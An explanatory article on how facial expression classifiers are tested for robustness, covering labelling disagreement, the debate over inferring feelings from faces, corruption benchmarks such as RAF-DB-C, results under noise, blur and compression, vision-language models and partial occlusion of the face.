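# Testing the robustness of facial expression classifiers: degraded images, hidden faces and deliberate evasion

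## What does an expression classifier do, and what counts as a failure?

An expression classifier is a computer model that takes an image or video of a face and outputs a label for the expression, such as "happy" or "angry", usually with a score for each possible label. Developers build one by training a neural network on many thousands of face images that people have labelled. According to Scientific American's *Expression of Doubt*, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and the smaller firm Affectiva offered such software by 2020, and companies were marketing or trialling it to improve adverts, assess job candidates and diagnose illness.

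To test how robust a classifier is, a developer changes the input and checks whether the output changes too. Any such change to the input, accidental or deliberate, is called a perturbation. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how the classifier handles an undamaged picture and what the "correct" label describes.

### One image, step by step

Suppose a café camera takes a picture of a woman smiling at a friend. The software first runs a face detector, which draws a box around each region that it scores as a face. If the detector misses her, or boxes a poster on the wall behind her instead, no later step can correct the error. False boxes are common in pictures from the web. For *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) ran a standard detector on images from three search engines and had annotators check about 450,000 of the results. The annotators marked 88,895 of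 them, nearly a fifth, as "non-face", but that category also included drawings, watermarked faces and badly distorted faces, so the detector's mistakes were only part of the total. The total also leaves out missed faces, because the team kept only images in which the software had found a face.

Next, a program aligns the face. It marks landmarks (66 points in AffectNet's case) and uses them to turn and scale the face so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every image. If the program misplaces the landmarks, the network receives a tilted or stretched face. On very small pictures, it may not place any landmarks. Mollahosseini and colleagues point out that most landmark detectors fail on the 48-by-48-pixel images of FER-2013, an older dataset.

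The software then crops the face and resizes it to the network's input size. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, cropped faces to 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 256 by 256. A tight crop can cut off the chin or forehead, and with it a dropped jaw or a raised brow. Enlarging a small face adds no detail. Some faces in ExpW, another collection of web images, measure only 23 by 23 pixels, so the software must produce about 124 pixels from each original one to reach 256 by 256.

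The network computes features from the resized crop, producing a long list of numbers that summarise the face. Older systems used hand-designed measures of edges and texture, while current ones learn their features from the training images. Learned features usually work better, but they can include shortcuts, which are patterns that accompany a label in the training data without being part of the expression. For example, if most of the smiling faces in a training set came from brightly lit portraits, brightness could raise the score for "happy". Dong and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers with such shortcuts fail after even slight changes in the kind of image they receive.

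Last comes scoring. The network produces one raw number $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called softmax turns these into scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With raw numbers of 4 for "happy", 2 for "neutral" and 0 for each of five other labels, "happy" gets a score of 0.82, "neutral" 0.11 and the rest about 0.015 each. The scores depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers, so adding ten to all seven, or subtracting ten, doesn't change them. A face that fits every label badly can therefore get the same 0.82 as a face that fits "happy" well, and a picture of the café's wall would also get seven scores that add up to one.

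### The labels and the people who assign them

Most classifiers choose among seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The first six are the "basic emotions" of the psychologist Paul Ekman. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes his best-known study, in which he asked people in a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various situations. American participants recognised the resulting expressions with high accuracy. Ekman did not intend the six to cover every facial expression. In an interview with Nature, reprinted in Scientific American, he said he had picked them for practical reasons, since emotions such as shame and guilt have no obvious display.

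Three datasets recur throughout the literature on testing. All of them consist of pictures from the internet.

| Dataset | Images | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, basic set | 12,271 for training and 3,068 for testing | About 40 people judged each image |
| AffectNet | About 450,000 with manual labels | 12 trained annotators, one per image; a second annotator for 36,000 images |
| FER-2013 | 35,887, in grey, 48 by 48 pixels | Search keywords supplied the labels; people removed wrong ones |

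The AffectNet team gave 36,000 images to two annotators each, who worked without seeing each other's answers or the search term used to find the image. They agreed on 60.7% of the images. Among the expression labels, agreement was highest for "happy", at about 80%, and much lower for "neutral", at 51%. The disagreements were far from random. When one annotator chose "fear", the other chose "surprise" 15% of the time, and when one chose "disgust", the other chose "anger" 13% of the time.

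AffectNet's annotators could also answer "none" for a face that looked sleepy, bored, confused or focused, and they did so 35,322 times. The usual seven-label classifier lacks this option, so it has to give such a face one of its labels. People found the category hard too. When one annotator chose "none", the other agreed less than 10% of the time.

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, give several reasons why careful people disagree so much about how to label a face. Everyday faces often show a mixture of emotions, but the annotator must name one, and a still picture leaves out the events that would separate fear from surprise. They also cite a tendency to lean towards anger over happiness when the expression is ambiguous or the image is poor, which means that image quality affects the labels as well as the classifier.

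Collecting forty judgements per image helps with some of this. Suppose 60% of people would call a face fearful and 40% would call it surprised. A single annotator would label it "surprise" 40% of the time, but a majority of forty independent annotators would do so about 10% of the time. The label is more stable, and the split in the votes shows how ambiguous the face was. But the label is still a shared impression, which may not be true of the person in the picture.

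Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, measures how often the classifier agrees with annotators. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the strongest models reach about 92% on RAF-DB (91.98% for APViT, 92.05% for POSTER and 92.21% for POSTER++). Tests on damaged images start from this baseline, which already includes about 240 errors on 3,068 images. The same three models reach only about 67% on AffectNet.

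High accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to another. When Jamróz and colleagues trained POSTER++ on RAF-DB and tested it on AffectNet, accuracy fell from 92% to 49%, even without blur, masks or attacks. Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on some expressions, because web collections contain so many smiles (AffectNet has about 28 happy faces for each disgusted one). On ExpW, POSTER++ had 73% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.50. Macro F1 gives each expression equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false positives.

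### A smile and a happy person

If the classifier outputs "happy" for the woman in the café, the label can mean that her face shows a smile or that she feels happy. Anybody can check the smile against the picture, but to check how she feels, one would have to ask her or know what had just happened.

The Facial Action Coding System describes a face in action units, which are numbered movements such as raising the cheeks (unit 6) or pulling up the corners of the lips (unit 12). The units don't depend on any assumption about emotion. Units 6 and 12 together form the Duchenne smile, which many researchers have taken as a sign of real happiness.

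*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a large review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), examined how far one can infer feelings from facial movements. It assessed reliability (do people make the expected face when they have the emotion?) and specificity (do they make it only then?). Reliability was better than chance but weak. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people showed the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions, and the average correlation between face and emotion was 0.31. When Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled only studies that had coded the full expression with action units, average co-occurrence was 0.13.

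Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. This gap is the more serious one for anyone who wants to infer a feeling from a face, because the inference depends on that rate. In the following example, every number except the 22% is invented. If people scowl in 22% of their angry moments, are angry 10% of the time, and scowl in 1% of their other moments, a scowl means anger about 71% of the time. If they scowl in 5% of their other moments, the figure drops to 33%.

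The limited evidence on smiles gives little support for inferring happiness from them. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* likewise finds no study that clearly supports reading these smiles solely as signs of felt pleasure. Barrett and colleagues conclude that commercial software "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

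Defenders of basic emotion theory, the view that certain emotions have characteristic facial signals, dispute this. Two of them, the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Disa Sauter, told *Nature* that nobody in the field believes in the rigid one-to-one mapping that the review attacks. *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside the review, argues that testing six emotions cannot show what faces reveal in general, since people distinguish dozens of varieties of emotion and also express them with the body and voice. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from Durán and Fernández-Dols's numbers. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and would be larger if the analysis had counted studies of amusement as studies of happiness.

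The two sides disagree less about the data than about what counts as a strong link, and the stricter standard seems right for a classifier. An effect that is large for social psychology can still be a poor guide to one person at one moment, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for under 10% of the variation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that the combined facial reactions to each of 2,185 videos predicted the average reported experience very well, although individuals varied a great deal. Software might therefore be useful for judging how an audience received an advert but reveal very little about one job candidate. Ekman, who stands by his theory, said that he had asked several of the biggest software companies for evidence that their products work and had received no answer.

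In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) distinguish how people produce expressions, how accurately observers infer the feeling behind them, and how observers respond to the outward appearance, whatever the feeling. The labels in RAF-DB and AffectNet record observers' responses to appearance, so high accuracy on those labels does not show how people produce expressions or how accurately observers infer feelings.

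### What can go wrong, and who causes it

A test of an expression classifier can reveal five failures.

1. The software finds no face. Many tests hide this failure because they start from ready-made crops. If a detector finds 90 faces out of 100 and the classifier labels 81 of those correctly, its accuracy is 90% on the faces found and 81% on the people present.
2. The label is wrong, meaning that it differs from the one that annotators gave.
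3. The label changes between nearly identical frames of a video, say from "neutral" to "sad" and back while the face hardly moves. Separate still pictures cannot expose this.
4. The label is wrong and its score is high. A user who discards low-scoring results as a precaution will keep this one. How well scores match the chance of being right is a matter of calibration, which needs measurements of its own.
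5. The label is correct for the expression, and somebody reads it as a feeling. No accuracy figure registers this failure, since by the dataset's standard nothing went wrong.

The causes also differ. Some are accidental, such as a shaking camera, a dark room or a hand passing in front of the mouth. In other cases, someone deliberately alters the image to make the classifier give a wrong label, for example by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. The person on camera may also put on a smile to get the label "happy", or keep a straight face.

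In the first two situations the woman in the café is still smiling, so a robust classifier should still output "happy" as long as people can make out her expression. A person who fakes a smile has changed the expression itself, so a classifier that outputs "happy" has labelled the expression correctly, whatever the person feels.

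## How far do blur, noise and compression lower accuracy?

Suppose the café's camera is cheap, the room is dim and the software sends its pictures over a slow connection. The woman is still smiling, but the image that reaches the classifier may be grainy, smeared or blocky. To measure the effect, researchers take labelled test images, damage them in fixed ways and count the errors again. A test set made this way is called a corruption benchmark. The usual template is ImageNet-C, a 2019 collection of damaged object photographs that made synthetic damage a standard test of robustness, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

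### Building the damaged test sets

MIVIA Lab's *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2020) introduced two such test sets for facial expressions, both made from the 3,068 test images of RAF-DB. The lab, at the University of Salerno in Italy, published its full results in 2022.

The first set, RAF-DB-C, applies 18 corruptions at five severities to every picture, producing 90 damaged copies of each and 276,120 images in all. Each group of corruptions imitates faults that a camera or network could plausibly cause.

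| Group | Corruptions | Faults they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, defocus, zoom, motion | Smoothing by software; a face out of focus; a person moving quickly towards the camera; a sudden turn of the head |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot | A hot sensor; random variation in the light that reaches it, for example in a shop window |
| Digital | Brightness up or down, contrast up or down, spatter, JPEG compression, pixelation | Changing light and automatic camera settings; dirt or water on the lens; a slow network; a small face enlarged to fit the classifier |
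| Mixed | Low contrast with high or low brightness; dark, low-contrast images with added noise, motion blur or pixelation | Exposure set for another part of the scene; a dim room, where the camera amplifies its signal or keeps the shutter open longer; a distant face in the dark |

The lab trained its networks only on undamaged images, with no blur, noise or JPEG compression artifacts. Its training routine did vary brightness by up to 20% and contrast by up to a factor of two, as is common, so such changes were not wholly new to the networks.

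The second set, RAF-DB-P, tests whether the label stays the same from one frame to the next. It turns each picture into ten sequences of 30 frames. In one sequence the face rotates by a degree per frame, in another it slides sideways by a pixel per frame, and in a third a loose crop gradually tightens around the face. These three imitate a face detector or tracker whose box shifts between frames. Five others slant the face, brighten it, blur it, change the direction of a motion blur or simulate droplets running down the lens. The last two add Gaussian or shot noise, with a new random pattern of the same strength in every frame. Since each sequence comes from one still picture, the expression never changes, and any change of label is a fault. MIVIA Lab has published the code for generating both sets, so anyone who has the RAF-DB images can repeat the test.

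### Corruption error, relative corruption error and flip rate

Let $E_0$ be a classifier's error on undamaged images, meaning the share that it labels wrongly, and let $E_{c,s}$ be its error on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The lab first averages over the five severities and then divides by the error of a baseline classifier on the same images:

$$E_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{E_c}{E_c^{\text{base}}}$$

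This ratio is the corruption error. A value below one means that the classifier makes fewer mistakes than the baseline. The relative corruption error compares how much the damage adds to each classifier's error:

$$\mathrm{RE}_c = \frac{E_c - E_0}{E_c^{\text{base}} - E_0^{\text{base}}}$$

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose a new classifier has errors of 12%, 16%, 22%, 30% and 40% at the five severities of motion blur, an average of 24%, while an old baseline averages 26%. The corruption error is 24/26, or 0.92, so the new classifier is slightly better on blurred pictures. But if the new classifier's error on undamaged pictures is 8% and the baseline's is 14%, blur adds 16 points to the new classifier's error and only 12 to the baseline's, giving a relative corruption error of 16/12, or 1.33. To summarise a whole benchmark, the lab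 averages each ratio over the 18 corruptions.

For the sequences, the flip rate is the share of neighbouring frames between which the label changes. With $y_j$ as the label of frame $j$ and $N$ frames,

$$F = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_j \neq y_{j-1}\,]$$

where the bracket counts one for a change and zero otherwise. Thirty frames contain 29 neighbouring pairs, so three label changes give 3/29, or about 0.10. A jump from "happy" to "neutral" and back counts as two. The lab again divides by the baseline's figure: if the baseline's flip rate were 0.08, the classifier in this example would score 1.29.

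Relative corruption error and flip rate mean little unless they are reported with the plain error, because a useless classifier can do very well on both. Both would be zero for a classifier that labeled every image "happy", since damaging an image would never change its label or add to its error.

### The 2022 results

Of the networks that MIVIA Lab tested, ARM had the lowest error on undamaged images, 8.05%. On the damaged images in RAF-DB-C, its average error rose to 23.93%, or about 734 wrong labels per 3,068 images instead of 247. VGG, an older network used as the baseline, had an error of 26.38% on the damaged images, only about two and a half points higher than ARM's. ARM's mean relative corruption error was 1.435.

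| Network | Relative corruption error (VGG = 1) | Flip rate (VGG = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 1 | 1 |
| SENet | 1.089 | 1.162 |
| DenseNet | 0.863 | 1.355 |
| ARM | 1.435 | 1.345 |

The lab took ARM's relative figure as a sign that the model generalises poorly. ARM's score on clean pictures was certainly a bad guide to its score on damaged ones. But with a poor camera, ARM would still have made fewer errors than VGG, at least on separate still images. On video the choice is harder, because ARM's label changed about a third more often than VGG's.

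A network can keep more of its accuracy on damaged images than another network does and still change its labels more often. DenseNet lost less accuracy than VGG, but its labels flipped more often than those of any other network in the table. Xception, which was tested but is not in the table, had the highest flip rate, 79% above VGG's. Adding variation to the training images and anti-aliasing filters to the networks improved several of these scores.

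Blur lowered every network's accuracy more than any other group of corruptions did. The lab's explanation is that networks of this type learn to tell classes apart mainly by fine detail, which blur removes while leaving the broad shapes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites similar evidence from object recognition, where networks that rely on texture are especially sensitive to blur. On a face, fine detail includes the creases beside the eyes and the wrinkles across the nose, so blur probably removes part of the expression too.

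### Noise and blur on newer classifiers

These networks are no longer the best available. In their March 2026 experiment, Dong and colleagues tested three of the strongest recent classifiers, APViT, POSTER and POSTER++, whose accuracies on undamaged RAF-DB images differ by at most a quarter of a percentage point. They also tested three versions of their own diffusion classifier, which adds noise to the picture and chooses the label whose description best helps an image generator predict that noise. One version had ordinary training. The other two had extra training to separate right labels from wrong ones, by a margin set using a generic description ("A photo of a facial expression") in one version and the description with the correct label in the other. All six models were trained on undamaged pictures.

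For the noise test, the team added a random number to each pixel value. The noise level is the standard deviation of those numbers. At level 50, about a third of the values shift by more than 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy on RAF-DB in per cent.

| Classifier | Clean | Noise 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 89.67 | 85.66 | 73.24 | 54.79 | 35.72 |
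| POSTER | 92.05 | 90.55 | 87.16 | 79.53 | 66.23 | 46.22 |
| APViT | 91.98 | 90.74 | 87.71 | 84.55 | 78.94 | 70.70 |
| Diffusion, basic | 83.67 | 79.47 | 79.04 | 76.86 | 73.99 | 70.93 |
| Diffusion, generic text | 89.08 | 88.62 | 87.94 | 86.51 | 83.31 | 80.44 |
| Diffusion, label text | 90.12 | 89.86 | 88.46 | 86.99 | 85.37 | 84.19 |

POSTER++, the most accurate model on clean pictures, is the least accurate at every noise level from 30 upwards. It trails APViT by one point at level 10 and by 35 points at level 50. An average over the five levels, of the kind RAF-DB-C uses, would hide this change by giving POSTER++ about 68%, which is too low for light noise and too high for heavy noise.

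An accuracy of 35.72% is lower than a program would get by labeling every picture "happy". RAF-DB's test set contains 1,185 happy faces among its 3,068 pictures, so that program would score 38.6%.

The diffusion classifier does much better under heavy noise. Its label-text version loses only six points between clean pictures and level 50, and leads all three conventional models from level 20 upwards. Noise may be a favourable test for it, since image generators learn to predict noise of this kind. But Dong and colleagues point out that the generator normally handles noise in a compressed version of the picture, whereas the test added it to the pixels.

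Blur produces a different order.

| Classifier | Clean | Blur 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 90.35 | 81.06 | 78.52 | 78.06 |
| POSTER | 92.05 | 90.65 | 82.17 | 78.68 | 78.10 |
| APViT | 91.98 | 78.94 | 42.37 | 38.79 | 38.56 |
| Diffusion, basic | 83.67 | 61.80 | 57.46 | 60.72 | 61.34 |
| Diffusion, generic text | 89.08 | 88.85 | 82.14 | 80.22 | 79.76 |
| Diffusion, label text | 90.12 | 87.74 | 78.68 | 76.92 | 76.50 |

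APViT, the best of the conventional models under noise, loses much of its accuracy under blur. At level 5 its accuracy is 42.37%, compared with 81.06% for POSTER++. At the two highest levels, APViT does about as well as the program that always outputs "happy", though this doesn't prove that it labels every face "happy". It is unclear why the models differ so much. POSTER and POSTER++ combine image features with facial landmarks, and blur may remove texture but preserve the rough positions of the eyes and mouth. That would fit the results, but this experiment did not test it.

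On RAF-DB, only the generic-text version of Dong and colleagues' model supports their conclusion that their training method gives the best results once blur exceeds level 5. It leads POSTER by 1.5 points at level 10 and 1.7 at level 15, or about 50 of the 3,068 pictures. The label-text version, which was best under noise, trails both POSTER and POSTER++ at every blur level. The basic version loses 22 points at the mildest blur level, where POSTER loses less than two, so the diffusion approach alone does not protect against blur.

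Accuracy barely changes between levels 10 and 15, and it would be easy to read this as robustness. In fact the two levels are almost the same blur. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a neighbour at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to

$$w(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the blur level. A larger $\sigma$ should draw in pixels from further away. But the team used a window, or kernel, that was always 15 pixels wide, so nothing more than seven pixels from the centre along either axis can contribute. At level 2 this makes no difference, since a pixel at distance seven would have only 0.2% of the central pixel's weight. At level 5 it has 38%, at level 10 it has 78% and at level 15 it has 90%. The weights are approaching a plain average over the whole window, and no higher level could go beyond that.

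The actual spread of the blur, calculated from the weights inside the window, is about 2.0, 3.7, 4.2 and 4.3 pixels for nominal levels of 2, 5, 10 and 15. The test therefore covers one mild blur and three stronger, increasingly similar ones, and it doesn't show how a blur that is really 10 or 15 pixels wide affects accuracy. A wider window for the higher levels would have avoided this problem.

The team repeated both tests on SFEW, a set of film stills with 436 test pictures. These faces are harder to classify, and all the models start from a much lower accuracy.

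| Classifier | Clean | Noise 20 | Noise 50 | Blur 5 | Blur 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 57.57 | 36.24 | 19.73 | 47.48 | 41.92 |
| POSTER | 57.34 | 45.18 | 25.23 | 49.54 | 44.72 |
| APViT | 57.34 | 45.41 | 26.15 | 25.92 | 23.39 |
| Diffusion, basic | 48.39 | 48.62 | 43.35 | 48.85 | 47.71 |
| Diffusion, generic text | 56.42 | 52.98 | 41.28 | 56.88 | 55.96 |
| Diffusion, label text | 56.12 | 49.77 | 41.28 | 50.92 | 47.94 |

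The diffusion classifier has a clear advantage under blur on this dataset as well. The generic-text version loses almost no accuracy and ends 11 points ahead of POSTER, a gap of about 49 pictures. Each picture counts for 0.23 points on a set this small, so small differences mean little. For example, the generic-text version's apparent gain at blur level 5 is only two pictures. APViT is again weak under blur and POSTER++ under noise, which makes these weaknesses less likely to be specific to RAF-DB.

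### Compression

A JPEG file saves space by dividing the picture into small blocks and rounding off the patterns in each, the finest ones most heavily. Video compression does something similar and also reuses parts of earlier frames. Strong compression should therefore have some of the same effects as blur, and also add visible block edges. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) shows that compressing a face to about a kilobyte first removes skin texture and detail in the eyes, especially in the whites beside the iris. The paper is about identifying people, but the loss of eye detail may also matter for recognizing expressions, because surprised and fearful faces typically have raised upper eyelids that expose more of the white.

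Direct tests on current expression classifiers are scarce. RAF-DB-C includes JPEG compression, but the lab groups it with six other digital corruptions in its scores. *Optimized Learned Image Compression for Facial Expression Recognition* (Li, Windsheimer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent figures, for a newer kind of compression in which a neural network encodes the picture. The classifier, a small network called ResNet-18, chose among eight labels for 3,999 AffectNet images. Its accuracy on uncompressed pictures was 49.71%.

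When the team joined an off-the-shelf compression network to this classifier, accuracy fell at low file sizes. Training the two together raised accuracy by an average of 4.04 points at the same file size. The jointly trained system reached 49.84% at 0.1 bits per pixel, which reduces a 256-by-256 picture to about 820 bytes, and 47.54% at 0.04 bits per pixel, or about 330 bytes. So heavy compression need not lower accuracy much if the developer controls both the compression and the classifier, but a café that buys a camera and a classifier from different firms doesn't have that control.

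Li and colleagues also found that accuracy was sometimes higher on compressed pictures than on uncompressed ones, and they suggest that compression can enhance useful features. The evidence for this is weak. At 0.26 bits per pixel, for instance, accuracy was 50.84% on compressed pictures and 49.74% on uncompressed ones, a difference of 44 pictures, and at 0.32 bits it was higher on the uncompressed pictures. The jointly trained classifiers had also received further training on AffectNet, which could explain why several of them exceeded the original classifier's 49.71% on uncompressed pictures too.

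The evidence for video is older. *Robust Emotion Recognition from Low Quality and Low Bit Rate Video* (2017) reduced the resolution of test videos, compressed them at several quality settings and measured how closely the model's continuous emotion ratings followed the reference ratings. The loss in accuracy was negligible as long as the video looked good, but became noticeable as visible compression damage increased. This is reassuring for ordinary video calls, but 2017 models differ too much from today's for the same quality thresholds to apply.

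### General vision-language models

Instead of a specialised classifier, a developer can now use a vision-language model, a general model that answers written questions about images. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 images from four expression datasets, giving each model the list of permitted labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 61.55%. On RAF-DB, InternVL3-38B scored highest, at 78.68%, well below the 92% that specialised classifiers reach.

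GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored only about 23% overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of their errors to blurry faces, which the two models tended to label "neutral". The figures suggest a problem beyond blur, because GPT-4o seems to have answered "neutral" to almost everything, including pictures that were clear enough for other models to label well. It scored 22.88% on RAF-DB, where 22.2% of the test faces are neutral, and its score for recognising happy faces across the whole benchmark was close to zero. A reluctance to judge faces, or a fault in passing on the images, would produce the same pattern. The benchmark was also not a controlled test of image damage, because it did not compare the same faces before and after degradation.

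Controlled tests of vision-language models use general images, such as street scenes, objects and diagrams, so they can only suggest what might happen with expressions. The largest test considered here, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), applied 49 kinds of change to the images in two question-answering benchmarks. On the more visual benchmark, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine models by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest setting of "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging the image by resampling lowered accuracy by up to 34 points at the highest setting. How bad an image looks to a person was therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lost. If the same holds for faces, the routine step of enlarging a small crop deserves as much testing as dim light or sensor noise.

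Saxena and colleagues also account for what a model can score with no image. They divide the loss in accuracy by the difference between the scores with the original image and with no image, so 100% means that the damage has removed the whole benefit of the image. The strongest resampling removed 65.6% of that benefit on the visual benchmark. The measure also works well for expression classifiers if the score for always answering "happy" replaces the no-image score. POSTER++ then loses about 105% of its benefit on RAF-DB at noise level 50, which means it scores slightly below a classifier that always answers "happy".

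The general tests differ on which kind of damage is worst. Strong JPEG compression did relatively little harm in *VLM-RobustBench*, but it was among the most harmful changes in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025), where models described pictures in a sentence. The two tests used different tasks, models and strengths of damage. Choosing an expression from a list is more like the multiple-choice task than describing a picture, but it may depend on finer detail.

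Stable answers are not always a good sign. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred pictures step by step until no outlines remained. On one benchmark of questions about objects, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. The models apparently didn't need the detail that the blur removed to get these answers right. Such answers would count as perfectly stable in a flip rate. With faces, a model might correctly answer "happy" for a picture of someone at a birthday party because of the cake rather than the person's expression.

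A model that answers in words could say that it can't tell. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a Claude model first named the exact bridge in a photograph of Kyoto. As the blur increased, it named only the city, and then answered just "Lake", with a stated confidence of 60%, but it did not decline to answer. One photograph is weak evidence, but "neutral" could easily serve as the same kind of vague answer for a face.

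### What synthetic damage leaves out

Benchmarks like RAF-DB-C start from faces that have already been cropped, so they don't account for faces that a detector would miss because of the blur. Some conditions are also hard to add to a finished picture. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) degrades general images with blur, noise, JPEG compression and reduced resolution until a model stops recognising what they show. It lists low light, unusual viewpoints, cropping and poor framing among the problems that its method does not cover. Similarly, RAF-DB-C can darken a face, but it can't reproduce lighting that leaves half of the face in shadow or the view from a ceiling camera.

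Real faults also occur together. In a dim room, the camera amplifies its signal, which adds noise. Its software then smooths away the noise, along with some skin detail, and compresses the image. The five mixed corruptions cover only part of this process. In a test reported in *Visual Style Prompt Learning Using Diffusion Models for Blind Face Restoration* (2024), an off-the-shelf expression classifier called HSEmotion gave degraded portraits the same label as the undamaged originals 79.73% of the time. The comparison doesn't use human labels, so it doesn't show how many of the original labels were right.

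A benchmark applies every corruption equally to every expression, but in real images some corruptions probably affect certain expressions more than others. People who laugh tend to move their heads, so motion blur may affect happy faces more often than neutral ones, and a classifier that handles blur badly would then miss smiles in particular.

A damaged test picture keeps the label that people gave to the original, even if nobody could now make out the expression. The classifier should ideally give such a picture no label, so an error on it is hardly a failure. Asking new annotators to label the damaged versions would show how much of the lost accuracy a better classifier could recover. This would need care, because people, like classifiers, may tend to label poor pictures as angry.

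Giving every severity equal weight also ignores how often each one occurs. A developer can correct for this by sampling real footage and weighting the results to match. If 90% of the frames were clean and 10% had noise at level 30, Dong and colleagues' figures would give APViT an accuracy of about 91.2% and POSTER++ about 90.3%. If the bad frames had blur at level 5 instead, APViT would get 87.0% and POSTER++ 91.1%, so the better choice depends on the camera's usual fault.

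Flip rates are harder to apply to real footage. In RAF-DB-P every label change is an error, because the face is a still picture. In a real video, a woman talking to a friend can go from a smile to a neutral face and back within seconds, and a classifier that never changed its label would be wrong. To measure stability on such a video, someone first has to mark the frames in which her expression changed.

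## What happens when part of the face is hidden?

Researchers use the term occlusion when part of the face is hidden, as when a cup covers someone's smile but not their eyes. *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2018) separates lasting causes, such as glasses or a surgical mask, from temporary ones, such as a hand or a turn of the head. Blur removes some detail from the whole face, but a cup hides one part completely, so the damage depends on where the expression shows.

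### How researchers cover a face

The simplest test puts a patch over part of a labelled photograph. In *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) covered 10%, 20% and 30% of RAF-DB's test images. The accuracy of the classifier POSTER fell from 92.05% to 89.76%, 86.86% and 82.53%. The same faces were tested with and without the patch, so the patch must have caused the drop. But an average over many faces does not show which part of the face mattered.

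In *Recognizing Facial Expressions of Occluded Faces using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Georgescu and Ionescu (2019) blacked out the upper half of every face. The accuracy of a network trained on whole faces dropped from 59.03% to 37.70% on AffectNet, and from 84.79% to 68.89% on FER+ (also written FERPlus), a version of FER-2013 in which ten people relabelled each image. After further training on half-covered faces, the network reached 49.23% and 82.28%. More than half of the loss on AffectNet, and most of it on FER+, therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with half-covered faces, and the mouth and cheeks still held much of the information it needed.

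A more realistic way to hide part of the face is to use a program that locates facial landmarks and pastes a picture of a mask over the nose and mouth. *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time* (Castellano, De Carolis and Macchiarulo, 2022) cites an experiment in which such masks cut accuracy on RAF-DB from 85.7% to 46.5%. A classifier that always answered "happy" would score only about eight points lower on the RAF-DB test set.

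Pasting a mask onto a photograph leaves the rest of the face unchanged, but people may behave differently when they wear a real one. Levitan, Rusk and colleagues (2022), in *Mask wearing affects emotion perception*, interviewed students by video, with and without masks, and asked questions meant to bring out positive, neutral or negative emotions. Online participants then rated pictures of 19 of the students from −10 to +10. Raters who saw only the upper face, cropped so that they could not tell who was wearing a mask, still rated the masked positive faces more than a point lower than the unmasked ones. The students may have felt less happy in a mask or shown it less. Either way, adding a mask to a photograph would not reproduce this change, so a classifier tested on such images could be given stronger smiles around the eyes than real wearers show.

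Photographs of people actually wearing masks, glasses or headsets include such changes. However, there is usually no matching picture of the same expression uncovered, so a wrong label may have nothing to do with the covering. Levitan and colleagues came close to a matched design, but each student answered different questions in the two conditions.

### Why a mask hides some expressions more than others

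The table lists textbook combinations of action units for the six basic emotions and separates the units a surgical mask would cover from those it would leave visible. Real expressions often contain only some of these movements.

| Expression | Visible above the mask | Hidden by the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Raised cheeks (6) | Lip corners pulled up (12) |
| Surprise | Raised brows (1, 2), raised upper lids (5) | Dropped jaw (26) |
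| Fear | Brows raised and drawn together (1, 2, 4), raised and tightened lids (5, 7) | Stretched lips (20), dropped jaw (26) |
| Anger | Lowered brows (4), raised and tightened lids (5, 7) | Tightened lips (23) |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised and drawn together (1, 4) | Lip corners pulled down (15) |
| Disgust | None | Wrinkled nose (9), lip corners and lower lip pulled down (15, 16) |

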